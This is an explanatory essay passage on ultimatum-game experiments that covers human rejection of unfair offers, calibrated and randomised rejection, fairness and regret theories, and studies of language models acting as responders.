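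Other groups respond very differently. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* compares Kenyan farmers with students in the United States, using data that Henrich and others published in 2006. The table shows the offerer's expected gain as a percentage of the pot.

| Offer | Break-even rate | Farmers accept | Offerer expects | US students accept | Offerer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
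| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 40% | 83% | 96% | 58% | 90% | 54% |
| 30% | 71% | 52% | 36% | 85% | 60% |
| 20% | 63% | 10% | 8% | 65% | 52% |
| 10% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 54% |

The farmers deter very low offers but make an offer of 40% more profitable than an even split. The chapter elsewhere puts their acceptance rate for 40% offers at 89%, and at that rate the offer would still be more profitable. The US students accept every unfair offer slightly too often to deter it. Their acceptance rates for the two lowest offers are only a few percentage points above break-even, closer than in any other group.

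Many offerers in both groups made the offer that paid best. Half of the farmers offered 40%, and the students' most common offer was 30%. CORE Econ points out that the offerers may never have calculated which offer paid best, and that the experiment can't show whether nationality, occupation or local custom explains the difference between the groups. In rural Missouri, responders were even more likely than the Kenyan farmers to reject low offers, and almost every offerer proposed an even split.

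The largest set of results comes from economics classes. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of General Economic Principles of Bargaining and Trade*, analysed 10,507 offers that students in ten countries and regions made on an online teaching platform. The average offer was 37% of the pot, and responders accepted 64% of all offers. The acceptance rate rose with the size of the offer and jumped by about 20 percentage points, to 94%, for offers of exactly half the pot.

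This jump is the main difference from the Arbital curve, which has none. A responder following the curve would accept a 49% offer 98% of the time. The students in the classrooms accepted it only about 74% of the time, so offering 49% instead of 50% reduced the offerer's expected share from 47% of the pot to 38%. Many of these students responded to a trivial shortfall much as someone with a hard cut-off would.

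Responders may have found it easy to refuse because most classes didn't play for money. In the few classes that Lin and colleagues identified as paying real money, offers averaged 47% and responders accepted 92% of them. Those classes provided only 108 observations, too few to compare offers of 49% and 50%. In the paid experiment by Roth and others, the jump in acceptance was less than five points and could have been due to chance.

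Offerers in the classroom data also seem to consider how likely others are to refuse. Offers tended to be lower in regions where responders were more willing to accept a low offer, although ten regions is a small sample.

### Why an average doesn't show that anyone randomises

If a group accepts $4 offers 79% of the time, its members might be randomising, each accepting with 79% probability, or 79% of them might always accept while the rest never do. The average acceptance rate is the same in both cases.

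Calvillo and Burgeno repeated each offer four times, which makes it possible to distinguish students who randomise from students who always give the same answer to the same offer. If all the students randomised at the same rate, their individual acceptance rates would differ only by luck. If each student always gave the same answer, every rate would be 0% or 100%, and the spread would be twice as large. The table gives the standard deviation, a measure of spread, in each case.

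| Offer | If everyone randomised at the same rate | Observed | If nobody ever varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| $3 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| $2 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| $1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The observed spread is much closer to the last column, so most of the variation comes from lasting differences between people. Some students answered the same offer differently at different times, but carelessness or a change of mind could explain that just as well as deliberate randomising.

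In the standard game run by Andreoni and colleagues, 24 responders each received 20 offers from changing partners, with $2.50 at stake each time. For 20 of the 24, changing at most two answers would make all their answers consistent with either accepting every offer or accepting every offer above a fixed cut-off.

This test isn't conclusive on its own, because someone following the Arbital curve who mostly saw offers between 40% and 50% would reject only one or two in 20, and would look like someone who accepts everything. The low offers are better evidence. The responders rejected 53 of the 60 offers below about 30% of the pot, whereas someone following the curve would have accepted roughly half of them or more.

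A group of responders could reproduce the break-even rejection rates without any of them randomising, if 17% always refused $4, 29% always refused $3, 37.5% always refused $2 and 44% always refused $1. An offerer who can't tell the members apart would face the same odds as with responders who randomise. If the offerer can recognise individuals, though, someone known to take $3 every time will be offered $3, while a responder known to randomise at the right rate can still expect an offer of $5.

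### Shrinking the pot instead of rejecting

Responders who can only accept or reject an offer can soften a rejection by randomising. In *What Do Bargainers' Preferences Look Like?*, Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie (2003) let some responders partly reject an offer instead. The offerer proposed how to split each dollar of a $12 pot, and the responder chose how many of the dollars to divide, from none (full rejection) to all 12 (full acceptance).

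A responder who can choose how much of the money to divide can apply calibrated rejection without randomizing. Suppose there is $12 to divide and the offerer proposes to keep 60 cents of every dollar. If the responder divides only $9, the offerer gets $5.40 instead of the $6 from an even split, and the responder is certain to get $3.60.

In Andreoni's slides on *What do Bargainers' Preferences Look Like?*, responders in the standard game accepted 82% of selfish offers and rejected 18%. When they could also shrink the pot, they accepted 61% in full, rejected 9% and shrank the pot for the other 30%. The milder option halved outright rejections, but it also led people to penalise offers they would otherwise have accepted.

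The 2005 follow-up repeated this with 48 new people in the shrinking game, and its counts show how severe the penalties were. The offerer divided ten quarters, each in the same way. The table compares the average share of the pot that survived with the share that would leave the offerer as well off as an even split. The second share is calculated for the middle of each range.

| Offer from each 25 cents | Break-even share | Survives in the standard game | Survives when responders can shrink |
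|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| 10–11 | 86% | 81% | 69% |
| 8–9 | 76% | 51% | 58% |
| 6–7 | 68% | 10% | 54% |
| 4–5 | 61% | 16% | 39% |

Low offers reduced the offerer's payoff much less when responders could shrink the pot. In the standard game, a nearly even offer earned the offerer about $1.23 on average, and an offer of 6 or 7 cents earned about 19 cents. The second figure is rough because it comes from only ten offers. When responders could shrink the pot, the same offers earned about $1.13 and $1.00. This is closer to the Arbital curve, although responders also wasted a tenth of the pot when offers were nearly even.

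Gentler penalties seem to have encouraged lower offers, although theory had predicted fairer ones. Offers of 2 to 7 cents made up 18% of all offers when responders could shrink the pot, and 7% when they couldn't. Offers were also lower in the 2003 experiment, where Andreoni found that the change came from people who, as responders, cared only about money.

Andreoni and colleagues suggest that low offers felt less risky because responders often shrank the pot instead of rejecting the offer completely. If so, cautious offerers mind a one-in-six chance of losing everything more than a certain loss of one sixth, and random rejection would deter them better than shrinking the pot by the same average amount.

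### Why people refuse money

Perhaps people simply dislike getting less than someone else. In a model that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999, a responder who receives *x* while the offerer keeps *y* has a utility of

x − α(y − x),

where α measures how much being behind bothers them. Rejection gives both sides zero, so with $10 at stake the responder refuses any offer below 10α/(1 + 2α). Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, give typical human values of α between 0.6 and 1, which imply cut-offs between $2.73 and $3.33. To refuse $4, someone would need an α above 2.

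The model explains why people have different fixed cut-offs, but a responder who followed it would never shrink the pot partway. It also can't explain a sudden jump in acceptance at exactly half, since inequality changes very little between 49% and 50%. Still, dislike of inequality seems to explain some rejections. CORE Econ describes experiments in Papua New Guinea in which responders often refused offers of more than half the pot. Some disliked inequality even in their own favour, while others may not have wanted to owe a stranger for a large gift.

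People also care about what else the offerer could have proposed. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this with games in which the offerer chose between two proposals, one of which was always $8 for the offerer and $2 for the responder. Responders refused that split more often when the other option was an even split than when the offerer had nothing better to propose. The money was the same in each case, so dislike of inequality alone can't explain the difference. But some people refused the $2 even when the offerer had no choice, so the offerer's intent can't explain every refusal either.

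Lin and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to reject a low offer from a computer or a disinterested third party than one from a person who profits from it.

This is consistent with a policy of deterrence. A responder interested only in deterrence should accept $2 from someone who couldn't have offered more, because refusing it has no effect on future offers. Yudkowsky therefore thinks people behave much like agents who know that others are reasoning about them. However, a person who never thinks about the next offer would behave the same way if they wanted to punish someone for being unfair.

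Competition between responders helps show whether people calculate how often to reject unfair offers or react to whether a refusal would hurt the offerer. If the offerer needs only one of two responders to accept, each has to reject more often to deter a greedy demand. In an experiment that CORE Econ describes, individual responders instead rejected fewer offers when they had a competitor, and the average accepted offer fell from 43% of the pot to 26%. CORE Econ explains that refusing no longer reliably punishes the offerer, because the other responder may accept. These responders were reacting to whether a refusal would hurt the offerer, not calculating how often they needed to refuse.

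Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan, in *Ultimatum game: regret or fairness?*, try to explain refusals of unfair offers without fairness. In their theory, refusing makes sense if the responder regrets losing the offer less than the offerer regrets not making a better one. Suppose the offerer can offer $2 or $5 out of $10, and the responder accepts $2 with probability p. On average, refusals then cost the responder 2(1 − p) dollars, and offering $2 instead of $5 costs the offerer 5 − 8p dollars. The offerer's loss is larger only if p is below one half.

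The break-even rule is less demanding. It requires only that the offerer lose something by being greedy, so it allows any p below 62.5%. In the simplest version of the regret theory, the limit is one half for every unfair offer if the alternative is an even split. The Californian students' answers meet this condition for offers of $3 or less, but not for $4.

The regret theory also predicts that refusing a greedy offer won't work if the offerer's only alternative is to give the responder $8. If the responder accepts with probability p, the offerer loses 2 − 8p by being greedy, which is never more than the responder's loss of 2 − 2p. A theory based on fairness and intent makes similar predictions when both players value money equally. If one player is richer, the regret theory predicts that they can demand more because they can bear larger losses, while a fairness theory probably wouldn't.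 Existing results fit both theories, so Aleksanyan and colleagues propose testing this difference.

Evolution may explain why people refuse offers from strangers they will never meet again. In *Fairness versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) simulated populations in which each player had a fixed offer and a minimum they would accept, and successful strategies spread. Low offers took over when players knew nothing about each other, but fair offers could evolve when players sometimes learned what a responder had accepted before, because responders known to accept low offers were offered less.

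Rand and colleagues (2013) showed in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* that fairness can evolve even without reputations, if chance has enough influence on which strategies spread. In both models, a fixed minimum acceptable offer evolves. The models can therefore explain a general readiness to refuse unfair offers, but not rejection with calibrated probability.

An inherited habit of refusing unfair offers should show up most when people don't stop to think. Earlier studies that Calvillo and Burgeno review mostly support this. People reject more unfair offers when they are short of time, short of sleep or drunk, and fewer after a ten-minute delay. But in one experiment, people accepted more unfair offers when magnetic pulses disrupted part of their prefrontal cortex, which helps control impulses. Refusing may therefore also take self-control.

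If refusal is partly automatic, the threat to refuse an unfair offer is more believable, because the responder doesn't have to decide each time whether refusing is worth the lost money. The evidence fits a mixture of anger at greedy intentions and dislike of inequality. Either could have evolved because it improved the offers people received.

### Language models as responders

A language model can randomise its response without dice. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1 it draws according to those probabilities, and at temperature 0 it takes the most likely option. A model that gave "accept" an 83% probability for a $4 offer would be using calibrated rejection at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the same model would always accept the offer. It would also accept $1, because the break-even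 rates for all positive offers in the $10 game are above 50%.

Researchers use different temperature settings when they put language models through economic experiments. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 such published studies in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. Three used a temperature of 0 and five used 1.

Corazzini and colleagues had Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, play the ultimatum game at temperature 1 with pots of 2 to 10. They ran each combination 100 times and recorded the lowest offer the model accepted more than half the time. That offer was close to 1, and they conclude that the model accepts almost any positive offer.

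However, a model on the Arbital curve would look the same by this measure, because it would accept an offer of 1 from a pot of 10 about 55% of the time. Acceptance rates for each offer would distinguish the two. With 100 runs, an observed rate would usually be within about eight percentage points of the true one, which is close enough to distinguish 55% from 100%.

The researchers also estimate Gemma's α at 0.454, lower than is typical for people. With a pot of 10, that α would mean refusing any offer below about 2.4, but Gemma accepts 1, so its acceptance threshold is probably the better guide. Gemma was generous when making offers, giving away 46% to 48% of the pot on average when the researchers assigned genders to the players.

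*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a paper on negotiation between AI agents, summarises several studies in which models turned down low offers unless instructed to be purely rational maximisers. It also reports that how closely the models resemble people depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

Models that reason before answering may be more willing to accept unfair offers. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning makes models better at maximising expected value. Qwen3-4B, the small model the paper studied most closely, switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average. A responder that maximised expected value on a single offer would always take the money. An offerer that did the same would be close to the risk-neutral one that the break-even formula assumes,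 so even a small safety margin could deter it from making unfair offers if it knew the acceptance rate.

That behaviour changed easily with the prompt. When told to feel fear, the model almost never gambled, so as an offerer it might avoid any demand that risked rejection. Tak and colleagues also found that inducing sadness or disgust led to more rejections in the ultimatum game. A rejection rate that suits a model under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another.

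Some experiments can't detect random rejection. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the responder has to give the smallest share of $100 it would accept, as a single whole number. Every model therefore has to state a fixed cut-off, even one that would accept a $40 offer five times in six.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) covers more models but has few games in each condition. It gave fair or greedy beliefs to six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, and ran 2,700 simulated games in batches of ten. Even if all ten offers in a batch were 40%, a responder on the Arbital curve would have about a 16% chance of accepting every one, so one batch isn't enough to reliably distinguish it from a responder that accepts everything. In the study, a fair-minded responder is also expected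 to hold out for half, whereas most people accept 40%.

A better test is to ask for a decision on a specific offer many times. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) does this with offers out of 100 tokens, comparing agents told to care about fairness with a baseline of 40 neutral agents. Forty answers are enough to distinguish an 83% acceptance rate from 100%, but researchers would need several hundred to distinguish 83% from 80%, a difference that could decide whether making an unfair offer is profitable.

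The form of the question also affects how models respond. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models on a set of games that included the ultimatum game. Replacing open answers with multiple choice significantly changed all four models' behaviour in about half of the games. Giving a model a persona, such as an occupation, also changed its preferences. A measured acceptance rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings, and an offerer who doesn't know these may predict the rate badly.

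None of this shows that any language model rejects unfair offers at close to the break-even rate. Most of the models are small or well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, which may respond differently.

People might not object to an agent that sometimes refused unfair offers. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged how appropriate it would be to reject various offers when a model was acting for one of the players. They considered a model's rejections no less appropriate than a person's.
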